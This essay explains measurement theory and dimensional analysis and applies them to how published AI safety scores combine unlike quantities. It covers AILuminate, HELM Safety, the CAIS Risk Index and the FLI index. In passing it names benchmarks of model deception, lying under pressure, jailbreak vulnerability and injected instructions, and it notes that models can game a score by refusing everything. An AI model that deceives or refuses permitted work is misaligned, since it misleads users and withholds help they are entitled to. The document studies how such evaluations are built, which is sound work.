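# Adding unlike quantities in AI safety scores: units, dimensionless metrics and composite indices

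## Units, scales and what a composite score is

A composite score is a single number computed from several measurements. Body mass index combines weight and height, and some air-pollution indices combine the levels of several gases and particles. In AI safety, researchers count how many harmful requests a language model refuses, time how long a skilled tester needs to get past its safeguards, or ask experts to grade it from 1 to 5. They then combine the results into one score to rank models.

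A composite score usually combines its components by addition, as a sum or an average, with or without weights. Adding quantities of the same kind is straightforward. For example, two hours of testing plus three hours is five hours. It is much less clear what the sum of a refusal rate and a number of hours means. Explaining this requires some terms, mostly from physics and mathematical psychology.

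### Units and dimensions

A unit is an agreed reference amount, such as the metre or the hour. A dimension is the kind of quantity being measured, such as length or time. Multiplying by a constant converts between units of the same dimension, so two hours is the same duration as 120 minutes or 7,200 seconds. Hours can't be converted to kilograms this way because time and mass are different dimensions.

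Schoolchildren learn that they may not add a height to a weight, but they later learn to multiply a speed by a time. Physicists generalise the ban on such sums as the principle of dimensional homogeneity, which requires terms that are added, subtracted or equated to have the same dimension. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) open *Basic Measurement Theory*, a long chapter that set out much of the modern theory, by asking why multiplication should make "more sense" than addition. The answer depends on what happens to a statement when the units change.

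Some quantities stay the same when the units change. The ratio of two lengths is the same number in feet and in metres, because the unit cancels. Metrologists call this a dimensionless quantity, or a quantity of dimension one. The vocabulary entry *quantity of dimension one*, from the JCGM (the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement), defines it as a quantity whose exponent is zero for every base quantity, such as length or time. Speed is not dimensionless, because it has exponent 1 for length and −1 for time. BIPM, the international bureau that looks after the metric system, gives the example of a filter's transmittance, which is the power coming out divided by the power going in, both in watts. Plain counts are also dimensionless, and so is a refusal rate, which is one count divided by another.

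The JCGM entry adds that such quantities "convey more information than a number". Its examples include the mass fraction of a substance in a mixture and the Mach number of an aircraft. Both are dimensionless, but a mass fraction of 0.3 has nothing to do with a Mach number of 0.3, so results without units may be as unlike as results with them.

### Scale types

Many safety results are unlike lengths or masses, and the vocabulary for describing them comes from a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide the question, and its 19 members debated for seven years without agreeing. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens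 had helped to devise. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by how far one can change the numbers and still have them serve their purpose.

A scale's type is the set of changes that can be made to its numbers without misrepresenting what it measures. Geologists rank minerals by hardness according to which mineral scratches which, so only the order matters, and the labels 1, 2, 3 could just as well be 1, 10, 500. Temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit have equal steps, but their zero is a convention. For mass, only the choice of unit is arbitrary.

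| Scale type | Change allowed | Examples | Comparisons that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving relabelling | Hardness of minerals, most expert grades | Higher or lower |
| Interval | New unit and new zero: *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | Also ratios of differences |
| Ratio | New unit only: *x* becomes *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Mass, length, periods of time | Also ratios |
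| Absolute | None | Counts, probabilities | The number itself |

The date on which a tester broke a model's safeguards is on an interval scale, because calendars start from different years. The time the tester took is on a ratio scale, so one attempt can be called twice as long as another. Stevens also listed a nominal scale, where numbers only name things, as on football shirts. He treated counting as a ratio scale, but Suppes and Zinnes later gave it its own type, the absolute scale, because a count leaves no unit to choose.

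### Meaningful statements

The idea that ties scale types to arithmetic first appeared in Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*. Suppes observed that "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" is neither true nor false until a unit is given, whereas the claim that the sun has at least ten times the earth's mass is true in any unit. Suppes and Zinnes built on this contrast to define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every allowed change of the scales in it. When a statement involves several scales, Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, require its truth or falsity to stay the same when each scale changes independently of the others, and this requirement mainly determines whether statements about composite scores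 are meaningful.

Temperature illustrates the definition. Suppose yesterday's maximum was 100°F and today's is 110°F. In Celsius, the same maximums are 37.8 and 43.3. The statement "today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is therefore true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, where the ratio is 1.15, although the weather is the same. The difference can be much larger. For example, 80°F is twice 40°F, but the Celsius readings are 26.67 and 4.44, a ratio of about six.

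Ratios of temperature differences are the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. If three days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. The ratio is also 0.95 in Celsius, because subtraction removes the arbitrary zero and division removes the arbitrary unit.

A meaningful statement need not be true. Roberts's lecture slides *Measurement of Pollution* (2009) give the example "I weigh 1000 times what the Statue of Liberty weighs", which passes the test because it is false in every unit. The test rules out only statements whose truth depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

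### When averages can be compared

Changing the unit or zero point of an interval scale does not change which of two averages is larger. Suppose two groups of measurements on the same interval scale have means *M*₁ and *M*₂, with *M*₁ larger. Replacing every *x* by *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, changes the means to *aM*₁ + *b* and *aM*₂ + *b*. The first is still larger, because both means are multiplied by the same positive factor and shifted by the same constant. It is therefore meaningful to say that January was warmer on average than February.

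This doesn't justify every sum on an interval scale. For example, if three days are at 5, 10 and 20°C, the first two temperatures add up to 15, which is less than the third. In Fahrenheit, the temperatures are 41, 50 and 68, and the first two add up to 91, which is more than the third. The order changes because the conversion adds the 32-degree offset twice to the sum but only once to the third temperature. Suppes and Zinnes stress that whether addition is allowed depends on the whole statement, not just the scale type.

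Even comparisons of means fail on ordinal scales. In an example from Roberts, listeners rate machines for loudness from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, with a mean of 3, and the other gets 4, 4 and 2, with a higher mean of 3.33. But if only the order of the labels matters, the five grades could equally be 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100. The first group then has the higher mean, 65 against 63.33. The medians keep their order under both labellings (3 against 4, then 65 against 75). Comparisons of mean expert grades for the conduct of AI models can reverse in the same way.

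People have long disagreed about how much to worry about this. Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should take means of ordinal data, but he allowed the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He noted that the error grows as the steps between scale points become more unequal. Roberts concedes that if equal spacing really is part of a five-point scale, then the scale isn't ordinal and his example no longer applies. Mayo-Wilson, in *Measured Inference*, separates two questions that people in this dispute tend to conflate. Suppose men in a company rate its harassment policy at 3.2 out of 7 on average and women at 2.1. A statistician can conclude that the two sets of answers differ without violating measurement theory. To conclude that the two groups are satisfied to different degrees, the statistician also needs an assumption about how answers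 relate to satisfaction.

A refusal rate is on an absolute scale when it is treated as a frequency, but it may be only ordinal when it is used to measure something else, such as how safe a model is. Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a memory experiment in which one group's recall rate falls by about 0.25 and another's by about 0.08. If recall rises nonlinearly with memory strength, the second group may have lost more memory (0.3 against 0.2 in his example). Similarly, if a model's refusal rate drops from 0.95 to 0.80, we can't infer from that alone how much its safety has dropped.

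### Two models and a change of unit

Suppose model A refuses a fraction 0.95 of harmful requests, and a skilled tester needs 2.0 hours to get past its safeguards. Model B refuses 0.80, and the tester needs 2.1 hours. Higher is better on both measures, so a hasty evaluator might simply add them.

| | Refusal rate | Time to get past safeguards | Sum, time in hours | Sum, time in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
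| Model A | 0.95 | 2.0 hours | 2.95 | 120.95 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 2.1 hours | 2.90 | 126.80 |

Model A scores higher when the times are in hours, but B scores higher in minutes, by what looks like a comfortable margin, even though the models and their test results are the same. The two tie at 3.95 when the unit is 40 minutes; any longer unit favours A and any shorter one favours B. Writing the refusal rates as percentages and leaving the times in minutes puts A ahead again, by 215 to 206.

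Adding height and weight raises the same problem. Suppes and Zinnes take the claim that weight plus height equals some constant for every person in a group, then let each unit change separately. The sum *x* + *y* becomes *kx* + *my*, and no adjustment of the constant can restore the original claim, because *k* and *m* are independent. With the two models, only the unit of time can change, but that is enough to cause the problem.

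An evaluator could reply that the score is defined as the refusal rate plus the time in hours. That definition gives a definite ranking, but the choice of hours is a hidden weight that sets how much resistance time counts relative to refusals, probably without the evaluator meaning it to. Six extra minutes of resistance make up for a refusal rate ten percentage points lower, whereas if time were measured in minutes, six extra seconds would be enough.

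Multiplying the two quantities avoids the reversal. A's product is 1.90 and B's is 1.68 in hours, or 114 and 100.8 in minutes, and A leads in any unit because changing the unit multiplies both products by the same factor. This answers the opening puzzle of Suppes and Zinnes, and it is why Roberts recommends comparing geometric means (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers) when ratio scales have independent units. A product still assumes a trade-off, though. A model that refused half as many requests as another but held out twice as long would get the same score, and no theorem about units establishes that the two are equally safe.

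A shared unit does not guarantee a sensible sum either. In the early 1970s analysts added up the mass of every air pollutant and found that carbon monoxide made up over half of the total. This finding is meaningful because every term is a mass, but a unit of carbon monoxide does far less harm than a unit of nitrogen oxides. The American health-based limits that Roberts cites allow 7,800 units of carbon monoxide and 330 of nitrogen oxides. When analysts divided each pollutant by its own tolerance level before adding, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2 per cent. The new index was a sum of dimensionless quantities, so changing the units could not affect it, but it treated five pollutants at 20 per cent of their harmful levels as being as bad as one pollutant at 100 per cent.

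So when does a sum of unlike safety results mean anything? There are five main views:

- Unlike quantities cannot be added, and a refusal rate plus a time is no more a quantity than a height plus a weight.
- Normalisation, which means rescaling each measurement to a common range or spread, removes the units and makes the addition legitimate.
- A weight expresses an exchange rate, that is, how much of one quantity makes up for a given loss of another, and a sum is as good as the case for its rates.
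- Only measures of a single latent trait, an unobserved property that researchers infer from a pattern of test results, belong in one average.
- Evaluators should combine safety results without adding them, for instance by setting a minimum for each, so that a good result on one test cannot offset a bad result on another.

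## How AI safety scores are built today

Stanford researchers, two non-profits, an industry consortium and a testing firm have all published AI safety scores since late 2024. They use percentages, ratings and letter grades, which don't change when somebody switches from hours to minutes. None of them adds hours to a refusal rate, as the hasty evaluator did with models A and B. The things they add together still vary a lot, from counts of bad responses to experts' opinions of a company's whistleblowing policy.

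### Counting responses

The most uniform of these scores comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. Its AILuminate benchmark puts prompts to a chatbot in 12 hazard categories, which include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, privacy, and advice on subjects such as health or elections. Every test is a single prompt with a single response. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, in which a group of specially trained language models classifies each response as violating or not violating a written standard. The classification ignores how bad a violation is, and the score is just a percentage:

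score = 100% × violating responses ÷ all responses

Like a refusal rate, this percentage is dimensionless and on an absolute scale. MLCommons computes the overall score from all the responses together rather than averaging 12 category scores, so a category with more prompts has more influence on the result.

MLCommons then converts the percentage into one of five grades. The top grade has a fixed threshold, which no system available when MLCommons set it could meet. The other four depend on the ratio between a system's score and a reference score, which is the second-best score among systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

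| Grade | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference score |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | 3 times the reference score or more |

Suppose the reference score is 2 per cent. A system at 0.9 per cent gets Very Good, while systems at 1.1 and 2.9 per cent both get Good. If the reference later improves to 1 per cent, the system at 0.9 drops to Good and the one at 2.9 drops to Fair, although neither has changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and the standard to rise with it. So the percentage is on an absolute scale, but the grade is ordinal and depends partly on which other systems are available at the time.

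The overall grade is meant for people without technical training who have to decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. Ghosh and colleagues say that no evaluation can guarantee safety and that the error band around a result can span several grades. The largest source of error they have seen is the models that classify responses. MLCommons tuned these models to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. The reference score has the same bias, so dividing by it removes much of the effect on the grades.

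If a score counts only harmful responses, a model can do well by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces a Safety Index that tries to prevent this. The firm measures the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses and the percentage of harmless requests about the same type of harm that it answers. It uses four public evaluations and one of its own, which tests whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques. It then combines the two percentages in a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives priority to refusals because the harms are so serious.

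As a made-up example, an ordinary weighted average could give refusals a weight of 0.7 and answers a weight of 0.3. A model that refuses everything would then score 70, and one that gets 90 per cent right on both kinds of request would score 90. Both inputs are percentages of requests handled correctly, but someone still has to decide how many unhelpful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Artificial Analysis says the index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose a model, and calls this version a starting point. The index leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement.

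### Averaging different benchmarks

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM Safety in November 2024. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, were worried that developers were each reporting their own choice of tests. They cite a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found 102 safety benchmarks dating from 2018 or later, of which evaluators of leading models had used only 12. Their remedy was to run 24 models on the same five benchmarks:

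- HarmBench tests whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its safeguards.
- BBQ tests for social discrimination.
- SimpleSafetyTests is a further set of tests for unsafe responses.
- AnthropicRedTeam tests how a model copes with adversarial probing.
- XSTest looks at the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes HELM Safety results for eight companies' models, retrieved in May 2026, and explains how they are scored. The BBQ score is the share of questions on which the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. For the other four benchmarks, two language models rate the responses. All five results are put on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means fewer safety risks, and the overall score is their equally weighted mean.

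HELM Safety averages one accuracy rate with four sets of judges' ratings. All five look alike once they are on the same scale, but a judge's rating is closer to an expert's grade than to a count, so it may be only ordinal.

Two models can get nearly the same mean from very different individual scores. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, averages 0.81, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averages 0.80.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
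| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Google's Gemini has a BBQ score of 0.00 in the same results. The table lists its average as 0.87, which is the mean of its other four scores. The mean of all five is 0.70. The zero probably stands for a missing or failed run. If it were a real result, Gemini would drop from a tie with xAI's Grok 4.3 to second-last place, ahead of Mistral's model.

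The inputs are less alike in the Risk Index, which the Center for AI Safety introduced in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* in late 2025. The Center, a research non-profit, runs each model through six tests of hazardous behaviour, averages the results and ranks the models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The Center and the Future of Life Institute describe what each test is about, but only two of the descriptions are specific enough to identify a unit.

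| Test | What it measures | Unit | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Willingness to answer hazardous expert-level virology questions | Percentage of questions | 42.3 | 84.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on 2,500 academic questions | Percentage points | 28.1 | 41.9 |
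| Agent Red Teaming | Vulnerability of AI agents to misuse and to malicious instructions hidden in their inputs | None given | 44.5 | 41.5 |
| MASK | How easily pressure makes a model lie | None given | 17.1 | 9.9 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in 30 text-based games | None given | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| TextQuests Harm | Wantonly harmful actions in text-based adventure games | None given | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Average | | | 34.8 | 42.3 |

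The virology score must be the share of hazardous questions that a model does not refuse, because the index counts lower scores as safer and DeepSeek's and Mistral's models both score 100. This fits the Center for AI Safety's description of the test as measuring a model's usefulness on such questions. The Future of Life Institute, however, describes the score as the rate at which models refuse them, which would make a high score good.

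All six numbers run from 0 to 100, and none depends on a choice of unit. But they measure different things, as a mass fraction and a Mach number do. The virology result is a frequency. The miscalibration result is a difference between two percentages, so a model can improve it by getting more answers right or by expressing less confidence. The two game-based results depend on how the test's designers tally deceptive or harmful actions.

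The score is the mean of six test results. Claude's results add up to 208.8, so its score is 34.8. Because the tests are weighted equally, one more point of miscalibration counts as much against a model as one more point of willingness to answer dangerous virology questions. Tests with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the ranking. GPT-5.5 does better than Claude on three of the six tests, but Claude's average is 7.5 points lower, and lower is better. The virology test accounts for almost 7 of those points, and the differences on the other five tests nearly cancel out.

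Missing results can also change a ranking. Alibaba Cloud's model has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so its score of 56.3 is an average of five tests. Lower scores are better, so it ranks ahead of DeepSeek's model, which scored 60.2. The models from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored about 90 on the missing test. If Alibaba's model had also scored 90, its average would be 61.9, and it would rank behind DeepSeek's.

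The Center for AI Safety uses the average to rank models for safety, and at the launch it called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model based on its score of 33.6. One reason for choosing these tests, according to the Future of Life Institute, is that their results correlate only weakly with a model's general capabilities. This makes it harder for a developer to pass off a more capable model as a safer one, a practice known as "safetywashing".

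### Averaging letter grades

HELM Safety and the Risk Index are also part of a larger composite, the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. This index grades companies instead of models. The latest edition, the fourth, came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. It uses 37 indicators in six domains, and the two benchmark averages are two of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. Other indicators concern bug bounties, watermarks, the military use of a company's AI, and whether the company has a whistleblowing policy. Many of these are facts about a company that have no obvious numerical value.

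The institute gathers the evidence into grading sheets without putting the indicators on a common scale, then sends the sheets to a panel of seven experts in AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in each domain within their expertise, so some domains have fewer than seven graders. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may care mostly about benchmark results and another about lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. Each reviewer therefore combines unlike indicators into one grade by judgment, and no formula records how they did it.

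The Future of Life Institute then converts the reviewers' letter grades to grade points, as American universities do: A+ is worth 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for D− and 0 for F. Its website gives a coarser scale, with whole letters from A to F worth 4 to 0, but the plus and minus grades it publishes only make sense on the finer one. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has ten indicators, like Information Sharing, or four, like Existential Safety.

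Letter grades are ordinal, so converting them to grade points means choosing the distances between them. On this scale, neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except that F is 0.7 below D−. Suppose one company gets a B+ and an F from two reviewers, and another gets two grades of C−. The averages are 1.65 and 1.70, so the second company leads. If an F were worth 0.4, a normal step below D−, the first company would lead with 1.85. The grading sheets define the letters by absolute standards of performance, which should help reviewers use them consistently, but reviewers who agree on what earns an F may still disagree about how far it is below a D−.

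In the published results, Alibaba Cloud's letter grade is the same as Z.ai's in five domains and better in the sixth, yet its overall score is lower (0.87 against 0.88). Averaging the published letter grades gives 0.68 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.57 for Z.ai, which reproduces neither the overall scores nor their order.

This happens because the institute averages the domain scores before converting them to letters. Each domain score is an average over several reviewers and usually falls between two letters, so the letter in the table only approximates it. The table doesn't include the domain scores, so the last two columns here show one possible set, invented to fit the table.

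| Domain | Z.ai, letter | Alibaba Cloud, letter | Z.ai, invented score | Alibaba Cloud, invented score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment | F | F | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Current Harms | C− | C− | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Safety Frameworks | D− | D− | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Existential Safety | F | F | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Governance & Accountability | F | D− | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Information Sharing | D | D | 1.1 | 1.0 |
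| Average | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In this example, Alibaba Cloud's 0.1 lead over Z.ai in Governance & Accountability shows up in the letter grades because it crosses the boundary between F and D−, while Z.ai's 0.1 leads in two other domains don't show up because they cross no boundary.

The invented scores only work if the institute rounds down, so that a company keeps a letter until its score reaches the next one. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, an F would cover scores up to 0.35, and the average of Z.ai's six domain scores could be at most 0.82, which is below its published score. The overall grades also suggest rounding down. xAI's 0.65 is much closer to a D− than to an F, but its grade is F. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the table gives it a C, although the text of the index gives it a C+. All nine companies' overall scores are also higher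 than the averages of their domain letters, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai.

Rounding down makes F an unusually wide grade, covering everything from 0 to just under 0.7. This hides the most detail about the companies at the bottom of the table, where Z.ai has three Fs and Alibaba Cloud has two. Rounding down also makes changes over time hard to judge from the letters. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98. OpenAI has since lost 0.03 points and dropped from C+ to C, while Alibaba Cloud has lost 0.11 and still has a D−.

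Disagreement among the reviewers disappears even earlier, when the institute averages their grades. Two Cs give a domain score of 2.0, and so do an A and an F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a domain.

The Future of Life Institute describes the index as an evaluation of how responsibly companies are dealing with the risks of AI. The institute wants to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, and so create "reputational pressure" for higher standards. AILuminate's grade, by contrast, is meant to help somebody decide about a particular system.

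HELM Safety is the hardest of the five scores to classify by the kinds of quantities it adds. Treating the judges' ratings as a kind of pass rate would group it with AILuminate, but the ratings and the BBQ accuracy come from different procedures.

| Score | What goes into the sum | Kind of sum | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AILuminate | Violating responses, as a share of all responses | Pass rates only | Number of prompts in each category |
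| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | Pass rates only | More weight on refusals |
| HELM Safety | One accuracy rate and four sets of judges' ratings | Different kinds | Equal |
| CAIS Risk Index | Answers to virology questions, miscalibration, vulnerability to attack, lying, and deception and harm in games | Different kinds | Equal |
| FLI AI Safety Index | Reviewers' letters, converted into grade points | Ordinal grades | Each reviewer's own within a domain, equal between domains |

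## The view that unlike quantities cannot be added

The hasty evaluator gave model A a score of 2.95 by adding a refusal rate of 0.95 to a time of 2.0 hours. On the view that unlike quantities cannot be added, 2.95 doesn't measure anything, however carefully the evaluator measured the two parts.

The strong version of this view concerns units. A true statement about the world should stay true when somebody swaps hours for minutes, and statements about sums of unlike quantities generally don't. Physicists have derived many results from this requirement. Many people meet a weaker version at school, as a rule against adding apples and oranges. It is weaker because three apples and two oranges make five pieces of fruit.

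### Fourier's rule

The French mathematician Joseph Fourier first stated the principle of dimensional homogeneity in *Théorie analytique de la chaleur* (1822, reprinted 1966), his book on how heat moves through solids. He wrote that every quantity has its own dimension, and that the terms of an equation cannot be compared if their exponents of dimension differ.

Fourier found the exponents by changing a unit and watching what happened to each number. Suppose the new unit of length is the old one divided by *m*. A length *x* becomes *mx*, since more of the smaller units fit into it. The heat that escapes from each unit of surface, *h*, becomes *h*/*m*², since the unit of surface has shrunk by *m*². The conductivity *K* becomes *K*/*m*, and the heat capacity of a unit of volume, *c*, becomes *c*/*m*³. The exponents for length are therefore 1, −2, −1 and −3. One of Fourier's equations gives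 the temperature *v* at each point of a bar:

d*v*/d*t* = (*K*/*c*) d²*v*/d*x*² − (*hl*/*cS*) *v*

Here *l* is a length and *S* an area. The exponents for length add up to −1 + 3 − 2 = 0 in the middle term and −2 + 1 + 3 − 2 = 0 in the last. The left side doesn't involve length, so every *m* cancels and the equation holds in feet as well as in metres. Fourier recommended this as a check, because if the exponents don't match, someone has made a mistake or left something out to save space.

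A rule of thumb for pendulums shows what happens when the two sides of an equation have different dimensions. For small swings, the period in seconds is about twice the square root of the length in metres, so a one-metre pendulum takes about 2 seconds to swing there and back. The rule equates a time with the square root of a length, so it fails when the units change. The same pendulum is 3.28 feet long, and twice the square root of 3.28 gives 3.6 seconds, which is wrong. Anyone working in feet has to replace the 2 with 1.1.

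Sums of unlike quantities fail for the same reason. Changing the units multiplies each term by a factor that depends on the term's dimension. If all the terms have the same dimension, the factor is the same for each and cancels. Otherwise some terms grow relative to the others, and an equation that balanced in the old units no longer balances in the new ones.

There is one kind of exception, which the physicist Percy Bridgman (1922) describes in *Dimensional Analysis*, an early textbook on the subject. A stone that falls from rest for a time *t* reaches a speed *v* = *gt* and covers a distance *s* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. Adding the two equations gives

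*v* + *s* = *gt* + ½*gt*²

This equation adds a speed to a distance, yet it holds in all units. After one second both sides are 9.8 + 4.9 in metres and 32.2 + 16.1 in feet. It holds because it combines two equations that each balance separately, and a reader can recover them by sorting the terms by dimension. Bridgman therefore says that an equation that holds in all units must be homogeneous only if it is the sole relation among its quantities.

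Bridgman also rejects a popular argument for the principle, that it is absurd to equate things of different natures, such as an area and a length. An equation relates numbers, so a number of metres can be added to a number of seconds, but the result usually depends on the units. Basing the view on units seems right, since it replaces a claim about the nature of quantities with one that anyone can check.

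### Buckingham's Pi theorem

Fourier's rule tests an existing equation. In 1914 Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the American National Bureau of Standards, published a theorem that limits the form an equation can take before anyone has found it. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, A. Vaschy had given an earlier version in 1892 and D. Riabouchinsky another in 1911. But the theorem kept Buckingham's name and his symbol for a dimensionless product, a capital Greek pi.

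To state the theorem, take *n* positive quantities *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ and write the exponents of their dimensions in a matrix, with a row for each base dimension and a column for each quantity. Let *k* be the rank of the matrix, which is the number of rows that don't follow from the others. Suppose that some relation *F*(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ) = 0 holds whatever the sizes of the base units. Then there is an equivalent relation

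*G*(Π₁, …, Πₙ₋ₖ) = 0

in which each Π is a dimensionless product of powers of the *q*'s, and none of the Πs is a product of powers of the others. The *n* quantities have shrunk to *n* − *k*.

Valorani (2026), in *The Algebra of Units*, gives a short proof of the theorem using linear algebra. The proof takes logarithms to turn products into sums. Let **y** be the list of logarithms of the *n* measurements. A change of units multiplies each measurement by powers of the conversion factors, so it adds some combination of the matrix's rows to **y**. Any combination of the rows corresponds to some change of units. These shifts have *k* independent directions.

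A product of powers of the *q*'s, with exponents **x** = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), has logarithm *x*₁*y*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*y*ₙ. Every change of units leaves this sum the same if and only if **x** is perpendicular to every row of the matrix, which means *A***x** = 0. By the rank-nullity theorem, this equation has *n* − *k* independent solutions, so there are *n* − *k* independent dimensionless products.

Whether the relation holds depends only on the values of these products. Suppose all the products have the same values in two sets of measurements. The difference between the two lists of logarithms is then perpendicular to every solution **x**, so it must be a combination of the rows. Adding a combination of the rows is just a change of units, so the second set is numerically the first set in other units, and the relation holds for both or for neither.

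As a first example, suppose the period *t* of a pendulum depends at most on its length *l*, its mass *m* and the acceleration of gravity *g*.

| | *t* | *l* | *m* | *g* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Length | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Time | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

None of the three rows follows from the others, so the rank is 3 and there is 4 − 3 = 1 dimensionless product. Call its exponents *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in the order of the columns. The rows give three equations:

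- Mass: *c* = 0
- Length: *b* + *d* = 0
- Time: *a* − 2*d* = 0

Setting *d* = 1 gives *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, so the product is *gt*²/*l*. The theorem says that the relation involves only this product, which must therefore have a fixed value. (Strictly, *G* could allow several fixed values, but a pendulum has only one.) Solving for the period gives

*t* = constant × √(*l*/*g*)

So a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, whatever its mass. This can be found without solving an equation of motion. The constant, which is 2π for small swings, comes from mechanics. It also explains the rule of thumb, because 2π/√*g* is about 2 with length in metres and 1.1 with length in feet.

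Large swings take longer, but the analysis cannot show this because the angle of swing wasn't on the list of variables. Hanche-Olsen (2004) includes it. The angle is already dimensionless, so it adds a column of zeros to the matrix and one more dimensionless product, and the period becomes *f*(angle) × √(*l*/*g*). The theorem does not determine *f*. In a letter that Jalloh (2024) quotes in *Metaphysics and Convention in Dimensional Analysis, 1914–1917*, Buckingham explained that "Physics came in only at the start", in the choice of variables, and that the rest followed by logic.

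### Applying the theorem to safety data

Model A's results are a refusal rate and a time. With two quantities and one base dimension, the theorem allows one dimensionless product, which is the refusal rate itself. Any number computed from these results that is the same in hours and in minutes therefore cannot depend on the time. Jonsson (2022), in *Theory and Application of Augmented Dimensional Analysis*, gives the simplest case, in which a pure number that depends only on one quantity with a dimension, and not on its unit, must be a constant. An evaluator who wants to turn a tester's time into a mark out of 100 needs a second time to compare it with, such as an eight-hour working day.

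A ranking of models A and B can also depend on their times, because the ratio of two times has no unit. The two refusal rates and two times give three dimensionless products: the refusal rates, 0.95 and 0.80, and the ratio of the times, 2.0/2.1. A ranking that stays the same when the unit changes can depend only on these three numbers. The ranking by sums must depend on something else, because it reverses between hours and minutes while the three numbers stay the same. At its strongest, the view is that measuring the parts more carefully cannot make the bare sum a fact about the two models.

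Other safety data do better. Suppose a company finds 12 harmful outputs a day from its chatbot, which has 1,000,000 conversations a day, and it takes 0.5 days to detect a problem. If time is the only dimension, the matrix has a single row:

| | Harmful outputs per day | Conversations per day | Days to detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The dimensional matrix has rank 1, so the three quantities form two independent dimensionless products. Dividing 12 harmful outputs per day by 1,000,000 total outputs per day gives a harmful share of 0.000012. Multiplying 12 harmful outputs per day by the 0.5 days to detection gives 6 harmful outputs before detection. Measuring time in hours changes the inputs to 0.5 per hour, 41,667 per hour and 12 hours, but both products stay the same.

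Fourier's rule allows these two numbers to be added, since both are dimensionless, and the sum is 6.000012. But one is the share of conversations that go wrong, and the other is the number of harmful outputs that people see before the company notices, so it's hard to say what the sum measures.

Suppose a second, smaller service has 10 harmful outputs a day in 2,000 conversations, and its owner also takes half a day to notice.

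| | Large service | Small service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful share | 0.000012 | 0.005 |
| Harmful outputs before detection | 6 | 5 |
| Sum, with the share as a fraction | 6.000012 | 5.005 |
| Sum, with the share per million | 18 | 5,005 |

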